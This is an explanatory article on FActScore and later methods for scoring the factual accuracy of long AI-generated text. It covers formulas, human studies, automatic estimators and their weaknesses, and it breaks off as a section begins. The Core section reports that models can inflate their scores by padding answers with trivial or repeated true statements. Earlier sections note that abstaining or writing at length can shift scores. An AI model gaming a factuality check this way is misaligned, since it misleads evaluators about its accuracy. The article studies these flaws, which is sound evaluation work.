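# FActScore and the evaluation of factuality in long AI-generated text

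## How does FActScore work, and what did the first study find?

FActScore measures the accuracy of long texts written by language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It breaks each text into short statements, checks each one against a trusted source, usually Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the source supports. Researchers at the University of Washington, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the Allen Institute for AI and Meta published the method in 2023.

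The method deals with hallucination, in which a model produces text that sounds plausible but is false. Sewon Min, one of FActScore's two core contributors, traced the problem to memory in an interview with the computing society ACM (2025). She said that a model memorises facts about famous people because they appear so often in its training data. For less well-known people, it often fails to recall the facts and produces something plausible instead.

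Such errors are easy to score in a one-line answer, which is either right or wrong, but harder to score in a 150-word biography. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE* that the average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 pieces of information, and that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false verdict would fail almost any such text and would give a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that was wrong throughout.

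According to co-author Luke Zettlemoyer's University of Washington page, Min completed a doctorate there in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. ACM also lists a research post for Min at the Allen Institute for AI.

### The definition

FActScore evaluates a text by its atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. These are usually small enough to judge with a yes or no. Earlier researchers often judged whole sentences, so when a sentence was only partly true, they had to either add a label for partial support, which is subjective and tends to lower agreement between annotators, or fail the sentence for any error in it.

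FActScore also judges each fact against a chosen body of text, called the knowledge source. Annotators decide whether that source supports the fact, not whether the fact is true in general. Min and colleagues chose this approach because sources sometimes conflict, and they wanted to judge facts by a standard that users of the generated text would trust. A fact counts as not supported if the source either contradicts it or doesn't address it.

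Let $y$ be a response, $A_y$ the list of atomic facts in it and $C$ the knowledge source. The score of the response is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. The score of a model $M$ is the average of $f$ over a set of prompts $X$:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[\, f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds} \,\right]$$

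Here $M_x$ is the model's response to prompt $x$. The condition after the bar excludes abstentions, where the model declines to answer.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Asked about a musician, a model writes: "Marta Vell (born 1951) is a Danish cellist. She studied in Vienna and won the Holm Prize in 1984 for a recording of her own sonata." The text contains eight atomic facts:

| Atomic fact | Knowledge source | Supported? |
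|---|---|---|
| Vell was born in 1951 | agrees | yes |
| Vell is Danish | agrees | yes |
| Vell is a cellist | agrees | yes |
| Vell studied in Vienna | gives Prague | no |
| Vell won the Holm Prize | agrees | yes |
| Vell won it in 1984 | gives 1986 | no |
| Vell won it for a recording | agrees | yes |
| The recording was of Vell's own sonata | silent | no |

Five of the eight facts are supported, so $f(y) = 5/8 = 0.625$. Suppose the model's answer to a second prompt contains 20 facts, 18 of them supported, which gives 0.9, and the model declines to answer a third prompt. The average excludes the refusal, so the model's FActScore is (0.625 + 0.9) / 2, or 76.25%. Each answer counts equally regardless of its length, whereas pooling all 28 facts would give 82%.

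FActScore measures factual precision, the share of the claims in a model's text that the source supports. It does not measure recall, the share of relevant information that the text includes, so a model can score well by writing little.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula. First, whether the source supports a fact must be beyond debate. Second, every fact has the same weight, so Vell's nationality counts as much as the year of the prize. Third, the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. Equal weighting is a simplification for any text. The other two conditions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, which is the main reason the first study used biographies. Both would fail for an essay on a contested question.

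### The human study

The researchers drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. They sorted candidates into five bands of rarity and four world regions and sampled evenly across the 20 groups. Obscure people are therefore probably more common in the sample than in ordinary users' questions.

Three systems then received the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name. They were InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions; ChatGPT, its better-known successor; and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine.

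One group of freelancers divided the biographies into atomic facts. To save time, they started from a draft by InstructGPT, splitting its facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The work cost $4 per biography. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

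Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to facts that were debatable. For example, the title of Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but his patent was for the metal detector, which Alexander Graham Bell had invented decades earlier. It is therefore debatable whether "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" is supported. The first assumption fails in such cases, though given these rates of agreement, they are uncommon in biographies.

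| System | Atomic facts per response | Supported (%) | Not-supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Abstained (%) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | **42.5** |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | **58.3** |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | **71.5** |

The formula doesn't specify whether irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, but the middle columns show that they do. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives its score of 58.3%. Irrelevant facts therefore count against a model exactly as unsupported ones do.

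Some facts were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier mistake. If an actor never appeared in a series, for example, the statement that the series is a television show doesn't belong in the actor's biography. Others were unrelated to the prompt, as when a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. PerplexityAI often copied off-topic search results, and about a quarter of its biographies contained unrelated sentences, compared with roughly 1% for the other two systems. This is a large part of why PerplexityAI scored only 71.5% despite having access to Wikipedia. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would be roughly 85%, based on the same table.

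The rarity of the person affected scores more than the choice of system did. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the rarest, and PerplexityAI's halved over the same range even though it uses search. ChatGPT's overall score of 58.3% is an average over a deliberately varied set of people, so it is a poor guide to how accurate the system's answer about a head of state or a minor regional politician would have been.

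All three systems also became less accurate towards the end of a text. Min and colleagues suggest this is likely because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear most often in training data, and because an early mistake can lead to others. A test made of short questions would miss the errors that accumulate later in a long answer.

All these figures describe systems from 2022 and 2023, and later models make far fewer errors on the same kind of prompt. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, a model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% on the FActScore prompts without web browsing, compared with 24.2% for its earlier model o3. With browsing, it reported 1.0% and 5.7%. OpenAI used its own set-up, so subtracting these rates from 100 does not give scores comparable with those from 2023.

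### The automatic estimator

Human annotation cost $4 a biography, so few developers could afford it for every new model. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator that approximates the score human annotators would give. It works in four steps.

1. A program cuts the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, guided by worked examples, breaks each sentence into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, a search system retrieves the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The passages come from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023 and run to at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) each.
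3. A language model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". Where the model's internal probabilities are available, the estimator compares those of the two words. With ChatGPT, where they were not, it looks for "True" or "False" in the reply.
4. In some variants, a nonparametric check gives a second opinion, and the fact counts as supported only if both methods agree.

The nonparametric check comes from *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022). An ordinary language model fills a gap in a sentence by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, using what its parameters stored during training. The nonparametric model can fill the gap only with a phrase retrieved from a given collection of texts. It turns the sentence with the gap into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning and context, and finds the phrase in the collection with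 the nearest vector. For example, given a sentence about where the church Hagios Demetrios stands, with the place left blank, it can find "Thessaloniki" in a passage on the city's patron saint.

The estimator checks a fact by blanking out each of the fact's tokens in turn, computing how likely the nonparametric model is to restore each one, and averaging the results. It rejects the fact if the average is below 0.3. In one example from the FActScore paper, the language model labeled "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as "True" even when given passages to check it against, apparently because of the association between the name and the nationality. But the nonparametric check rejected the sentence because a passage described Oboh as a Canadian architect.

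The researchers tried several combinations. The judge in each was either ChatGPT or a small version of Meta's LLaMA model that had been further trained to follow instructions. The table compares their estimates with the human scores. "NP" stands for the nonparametric check.

| Who or what judged the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
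| ChatGPT, from memory | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA, with retrieval | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA, with retrieval and NP | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

The second row shows why retrieval matters. When ChatGPT judged from memory, it gave its own biographies 90.1%, almost 32 points more than the human annotators did, and it ranked PerplexityAI last of the three when it should have come first. Adding Wikipedia passages cut the error on ChatGPT's biographies to 6.8 points and produced the correct order.

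Min and colleagues report an error rate of less than 2% for the estimator. This rate is the difference between two averages, the estimated score and the human one, so opposite mistakes cancel out. It does not measure how often the estimator judges single facts correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 facts are supported. An estimator that wrongly rejects 15 supported facts and wrongly accepts 15 unsupported ones still produces a score of 60%, which is an error of zero despite 30 wrong verdicts. In the study, random guessing missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points, while LLaMA with retrieval missed it by 14.1, even though it was much better at judging single facts.

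The researchers measured individual verdicts with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged facts that were really unsupported and the share of unsupported facts that the estimator flagged. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with retrieval scored 80.2 out of 100 and LLaMA with the nonparametric check scored 70.5. ChatGPT is therefore the better choice here for finding false sentences, but its estimate of the average was less accurate than LLaMA's because most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported facts. In a sample of 30 of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, 70% arose because the retrieved passages held no direct evidence. For example, checking that an actor was not in a film may require reading the whole page.

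The "less than 2%" also depends on choosing the right variant for each system. LLaMA with the nonparametric check was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The check can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it corrected LLaMA's leniency towards the first two systems but lowered an estimate for PerplexityAI that had been almost exact. ChatGPT with retrieval had the opposite pattern, with errors of 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points for the same three systems. No variant in the study stayed under 2 points for all three, and finding out which one suits a new model requires paying for human labels. The researchers advise running both variants and reporting how well they agree.

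The accuracy of newer judges also varies with the system being scored. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) tested four openly available models on the human-labelled facts. Alibaba's Qwen came within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but was off by 18.9 points for PerplexityAI. Google's Gemma did best across the three systems, but its errors still ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

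### Twelve models and human writers

Min and colleagues used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies of 500 new people, each described by 12 language models and by human writers. Human annotation would have cost $26,000. The software costs about $1 per 100 sentences, according to *FActScore*, its download page on PyPI, or about eight cents for a biography of ChatGPT's usual length.

The human-written texts scored well above every model's output, but they had an advantage in a test against Wikipedia because they came from DBpedia, a database that draws its content from Wikipedia. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored much higher than the other models. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but scores also varied among models of similar size. Of those with about 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored near 40% and StableLM scored 17%.

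The two recommended estimators, ChatGPT with retrieval and LLaMA with retrieval and the nonparametric check, produced scores with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. But correlation does not measure how high the scores are, and the two estimators' scores differed considerably. Lage and Ostermann later scored ten of the same sets of biographies with open models, using Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, to split the biographies into facts and Gemma to judge them. Their scores correlated with those of both earlier estimators at more than 0.99 but were lower than either's.

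| Model | Prompts answered (%) | Facts per response | ChatGPT estimator | LLaMA + NP estimator | Lage and Ostermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 37.0 | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 66.6 | 38.0 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

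GPT-4's biographies thus have a FActScore of 73, 60 or 50, depending on which models split the text into facts and judged them. The broad ranking of models varies far less than the scores, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT change places under the LLaMA estimator. Scores from different set-ups should not be ranked together, and saying that a model "has a FActScore of 60%" means little without naming the estimator.

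The 2023 set-up has also become difficult to repeat exactly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, developers using text-davinci-003, the model that split the text into facts, had to move to a replacement by 4 January 2024. Unlike the published formula, the downloadable software by default lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten atomic facts (about two sentences). PyPI lists the setting that turns this penalty off.

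## How was the method extended to recall and to other subjects?

Min and colleagues publicly released FActScore's code and the human-labelled biographies, and a single command installs the software. Within four months they had listed four papers that used FActScore to evaluate newer models.

AI companies later adopted FActScore's questions more than its method. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that uses FActScore's biography prompts but grades the answers differently. OpenAI's o3 model lists the claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. It then checks them in batches of ten by browsing the web and marks each one true, false or unsure. The test excludes irrelevant claims, which counted against a model in 2023, and OpenAI publishes the share of claims that are wrong.

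xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a model from Elon Musk's AI company, likewise describes FActScore as a set of 500 biography questions and marks lower scores as better. According to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web*, the new model scored 2.97%, down from 9.89% for earlier versions. Under the 2023 definition, 2.97% would mean that almost nothing in the biographies had support. xAI's figure is an error rate, and its models could search the web.

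### Precision without recall

Min and colleagues use a short biography of Mary I of England to illustrate the problem with ignoring recall. The biography accurately describes the annulment of her parents' marriage, her exclusion from the succession and the accession of her half-brother Edward VI in 1547, but it omits how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen. It would get a high FActScore even though, with such a large omission, it arguably fails to answer the prompt.

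Abstaining can also raise a score, because a model that declines every question about obscure people avoids the cases where it would probably do worst.

Min and colleagues therefore advise reporting the abstention rate and the average number of atomic facts with the score, since models with similar scores can differ considerably on these figures. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts, of which roughly seven were supported, while Vicuna's averaged 46, of which roughly eighteen were supported. Because three separate figures do not produce a ranking, later researchers looked for a single score that accounted for length.

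### LongFact and SAFE

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a set of prompts called LongFact and an automatic checker called SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which cover 38 topics and ask about either objects, such as people, places and events, or broader concepts.

In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) followed the same procedure to write more prompts. They told GPT-4 to ask a general question about something "very specific and niche" within the topic, without singling out its history, significance or any other aspect. When testing models, they also added a request for as many details and examples as possible, as SAFE did, which encourages long answers.

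SAFE follows the same decompose-then-verify procedure as FActScore, with two extra steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from the response, using FActScore's instructions almost unchanged.
2. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone. "She studied in Vienna" becomes "Marta Vell studied in Vienna".
3. It checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify.
4. The system searches Google for evidence.
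5. A language model judges whether the results support the claim.

FActScore could work without the second step because its estimator searched only the Wikipedia page of the person in question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticise the method in *VERISCORE*, using the example of a fact it extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, "His notable film credits include The Game". The sentence does not name Flaherty, so a search engine cannot determine from it whose credits to look for.

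### The F1@K score

Measuring recall properly would require a list of everything an answer ought to contain, and for an open question nobody has such a list. Wei and colleagues substituted a number, K, for the list. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in a response and $|C|$ the number of all its claims. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

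and the score is zero if $S = 0$. Recall rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, after which further claims affect only precision.

Suppose K is 20. One response makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 9/20 = 0.45 and its F1@20 is 0.60. Another makes 40 claims, 24 of them supported, so its precision is 0.60, its recall is 1 and its F1@20 is 0.75. FActScore would rank the short response first, while F1@20 ranks the long one first even though it contains 16 unsupported claims and the short one contains only one.

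Huang and Chen found the same reversal between two OpenAI models, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. On LongFact's questions about objects, GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly higher precision than GPT-4-Turbo (89.3% versus 88.0%). But GPT-4-Turbo made 109 claims per answer, compared with 52 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its F1@100 score was higher (91.9 versus 61.6). The other rows below are estimates based on each model's average answer length and precision, ignoring variation between answers. At K = 100, this method gives scores within 0.3 points of those reported.

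| K | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (estimate) | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| 64 (estimate) | 80.4 | 93.6 |
| 100 (reported) | 61.6 | 91.9 |
| 178 (estimate) | 40.6 | 66.8 |

GPT-4-Turbo's score for the same answers falls by more than a quarter between K = 64 and K = 178. At K = 40, the ranking of the two models reverses. An F1@K score therefore means little without the value of K, and the right value depends on how much detail the reader wants.

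Recall in this sense also depends only on the number of supported facts, regardless of what they cover. The biography of Mary I would reach full recall with K supported facts about her childhood, even if it left out how she became queen.

F1@K also changes how refusals are scored. A refusal contains no supported claims, so it scores zero, the same as a completely false answer. A model therefore cannot raise its average F1@K over all prompts by declining any of them.

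Printed versions of the formula differ, which matters for reproducing the scores. Song and colleagues describe $S$ as the number of supported claims, but their formula also divides it by the number of claims, which would make recall close to zero. Huang and Chen's formula counts unsupported claims towards recall as well as supported ones, but their reported scores are closer to what supported claims alone would give.

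### VeriScore

Almost every statement in a biography can be checked, but explanations and conversations also contain comparisons, advice and opinions. In one answer about the plant pigment betacyanin, a model compared it to a superhero cape, and SAFE extracted the comparison as a claim. No search will confirm such a claim, so the model loses points for a harmless figure of speech. Other statements can be checked but lose their meaning when split into shorter facts, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

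Song, Kim and Iyyer designed VeriScore for such texts. Iyyer also worked on FActScore. VeriScore's unit is the verifiable claim, which describes one event or state and includes the modifiers needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one verifiable claim, although it contains a person, a company, a date and a place.

In VeriScore, a language model extracts claims one sentence at a time. Its input is a sliding window containing the sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it. If the text answers a question, the input begins with the question. This context lets the model replace "she" or "the company" with a name during extraction, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. The model's instructions are to skip advice, fiction and opinion.

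Each claim then becomes a Google query. A language model reads the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results and decides whether they support every part of the claim. In the invented example of the cellist Marta Vell, the prize, its year and the recording would probably form one claim, which would fail because the year is wrong, whereas FActScore gave separate credit for the prize and the recording.

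The final score is the average F1@K for each type of text. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the tested models produced for that type, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for general chatbot conversations. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it makes each score depend on the other models in the study. Adding more long-winded models would raise K and lower a concise model's score.

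To test the extraction step, Song and colleagues drew 15 texts from each of eight collections and showed three annotators the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from them. The annotators chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and 19 of those preferences were marginal. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

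The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues, to save time and money, left out its relevance check, the step meant to remove claims not worth verifying. They argue that this check also deletes verifiable claims. But the omission doesn't easily explain such a wide margin, and annotators preferred VeriScore's lists for biographies too.

The researchers also counted how many verifiable claims GPT-4's extraction found per sentence in different kinds of model-written text.

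| Type of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |
| Answers to LongFact prompts | 2.24 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Answers to history questions from Reddit | 1.90 |
| Simple explanations for Reddit users | 1.71 |
| Short answers to questions about current facts | 1.00 |
| General chatbot conversations | 0.92 |
| Short stories | 0.03 |

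The near-zero figure for stories is good evidence that the extraction step can identify text with nothing to check. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 atomic facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, about twice VeriScore's figure for biographies.

### Does a ranking on biographies carry over?

Running VeriScore on 400 responses with OpenAI's models cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained two small open models to extract and judge claims. They used these to score 16 language models on six types of text, with 50 prompts for each type. GPT-4o had the highest average score. The table shows the scores of six models on four of the text types, and the last column gives each model's average over all six types.

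| Model | Biographies | Simple explanations | History answers | Chatbot conversations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 45.9 | 62.9 | 51.8 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37.6 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 30.0 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 14.1 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 38.1 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 43.5 |

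Qwen1.5, a very small model, ranked second to last of the 16 models on biographies but beat Claude 3 Sonnet on simple explanations and history answers. Mistral 7B scored far below GPT-4o on biographies but above it on chatbot conversations. A developer who had tested only biographies would have misjudged which model in each pair scored higher on these other tasks.

The ranking on biographies was still similar to the overall ranking. Song and colleagues compared the ranking on each type of text with the ranking by average score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The value was highest for biographies (0.83), though they also form part of the average, and lowest for chatbot conversations (0.56).

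Some of the differences in score reflect length as well as accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1106 version scored 12.5 points below the 0613 version on average, and Song and colleagues attribute this to its shorter answers of about 9 sentences instead of 16. They acknowledge that F1@K favours long outputs and that longer outputs are not always better.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, found a similar effect on 250 questions generated from Wikipedia articles, such as one about a cyclone's effects on the island of Réunion. They used VeriScore's instructions but checked claims only against Wikipedia, which served as a stand-in for the training data, because they wanted to measure whether models depart from what they learned in training, not whether their answers are up to date. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65.2% and refused 8.7% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B had a precision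 of 52.8% and refused 0.5% of the time. Qwen still scored higher on F1@32, by 60.1 to 58.5, because it said more.

### What an unsupported claim means outside biographies

VeriScore's main weakness is in verification. Annotators examined 320 claims from several types of text and the search results for each claim. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. For the other 42%, the results were inconclusive, usually because they didn't mention part of the claim or the connection between its parts. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" label.

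An unsupported claim is therefore usually one for which the search found too little evidence. For example, one model wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers, so the claim was rated unsupported, although it may well be true.

Longer claims make this more likely. Song and colleagues found that claims from simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's atomic facts. Splitting claims further doesn't always help. For example, one sentence said that a championship victory had "solidified" the martial artist Chuck Norris's reputation. A search might confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Song and colleagues conclude that their system often cannot distinguish hallucinations from other unsupported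 claims, so VeriScore is better suited to comparing models on the same type of text than to estimating how much of their writing is false.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI has reported much lower error rates on LongFact than these scores might suggest. Two of its 2025 charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the percentage of wrong claims on each set of prompts.

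| Model | Browsing | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | on | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | on | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| o3 | off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

When the models could browse, their error rates varied little by subject. Without browsing, o3's error rate on biographies was three times its rate on LongFact objects, probably because FActScore's prompts include many obscure people.

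Strong models are hard to compare when their rates are near 1%, and grading errors may matter as much as the differences between the models. In a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that human reviewers agreed with its automatic grader on 75% of claims. After examining the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans.

Models do less well on a broader set of tasks. Google's FACTS Leaderboard tests four aspects of factual accuracy, including whether a model can answer accurately from a document it is given. Even the best models got facts wrong about one time in three, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

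In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) returned to biographies, testing 29 models on his own life story and identifying the errors from personal knowledge. The best automatic judges achieved an F1 of 0.93 at detecting known hallucinations. This design avoids a problem with both FActScore and VeriScore, which can fail a true statement merely because no web page mentions it. However, one person's biography cannot show how models perform on other subjects.

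## What do the scores depend on?

GPT-4's FActScore ranged from 50 to 73 depending only on the estimator. Anyone computing such a score must also decide how finely to split the text into claims, where to look for support, and which claims to count. Several research teams have varied these choices one at a time, and some of the choices change the score by more than the gap between competing models.

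### Short facts or longer claims

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the problem of splitting with a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The atomic fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the year and the territory. A judge that finds a figure for another year, or one that includes the overseas departments, may reject it even though the original sentence was correct. VeriScore would keep all the details in one claim, but then the model would get no credit for a correct population figure if the year was wrong.

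TriQua separates the core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) from two qualifiers (the year and the exclusion). The judge checks all three together and marks any that lack support. Each counts as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, two of the three units are supported.

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had labelled for the first FActScore study. With their main model, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.893, compared with 0.878 for VeriScore. The average error per biography was 8.2 points for TriQua and 9.0 for VeriScore. Without partial credit, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points, so partial credit probably explains most of the improvement.

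The gain is small, and an older method, RefChecker (2024), often matches it. RefChecker splits text into bare statements of subject, relation and object. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.892 using the same model, but 0.855 using another, compared with 0.908 for TriQua. Biographies consist largely of simple facts, so they are a weak test of a method designed for complicated ones. The human scores also counted atomic facts, which probably favours methods with small units.

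Splitting short claims may not help. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence with each claim, their main model did best when it judged the claim whole (an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore). When a claim was split, wrongly rejecting one part was enough to fail the entire claim.

Finer splitting makes this more likely. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) gave FActScore's and VeriScore's splitting instructions to the same small Llama model. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 pieces per text, and VeriScore's produced 8.3. The verdicts on the original texts were less accurate with FActScore's instructions, which had an average F1 of 65.5, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's.

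In the biography part of this test, a passage passed only if every piece did. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true pieces. A true sentence then passes 86% of the time if it is split into three pieces, but only 57% if it is split into 11. FActScore is the share of supported pieces, so a single mistake lowers it much less.

The number of pieces also depends on which model does the splitting. Llama split sentences from ChatGPT's biographies into about 11 pieces each, whereas Min and colleagues had counted 4.4 facts per sentence.

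### True facts about different people

Splitting also discards the connections between facts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography by a Llama model in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another man, known for American football. The biography describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because every fact in it has support somewhere in Wikipedia.

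To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages for each name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Their alternative measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would assume to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks the group against that page alone. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both FActScore and D-FActScore.

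| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate.

These names are unusually ambiguous, so the gap should be smaller in ordinary use. The 2023 estimator also searched only the person's own page, which should prevent most such mistakes. The risk is greater when a checker searches all of Wikipedia or the web, as SAFE and VeriScore do.

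D-FActScore doesn't address other kinds of false connections. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a method that checks them separately would miss the false causal claim.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can also raise its score by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. They trained two models to write biographies full of either trivial or repetitive statements, and scored the biographies using FActScore with and without a filter called Core.

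| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher with trivial biographies than Mistral did with ordinary ones. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model must know something true about a person before it can repeat it. SAFE was vulnerable too, scoring Mistral's ordinary biographies at 61.7% and its trivial ones at 84.8%. F1@K offers little protection because trivialities also count towards recall.

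Core filters the claims after splitting and before checking. It gives each claim $c$ a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that is nearly certain given $H$ has a weight close to zero, while a surprising claim has a high one. Core then selects the claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim implies another.

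Core's filtering can also remove legitimate credit. In the invented biography of Marta Vell, "Vell won it in 1984" implies "Vell won the Holm Prize". Core would probably keep the more specific claim, which has the wrong year, and drop the one that the source supports. Core lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not compare these scores with human judgements, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing padding and how much from removing useful claims.

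### The knowledge source

Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had labelled Not-supported in PerplexityAI's biographies, and sorted them by the reason they lacked support.

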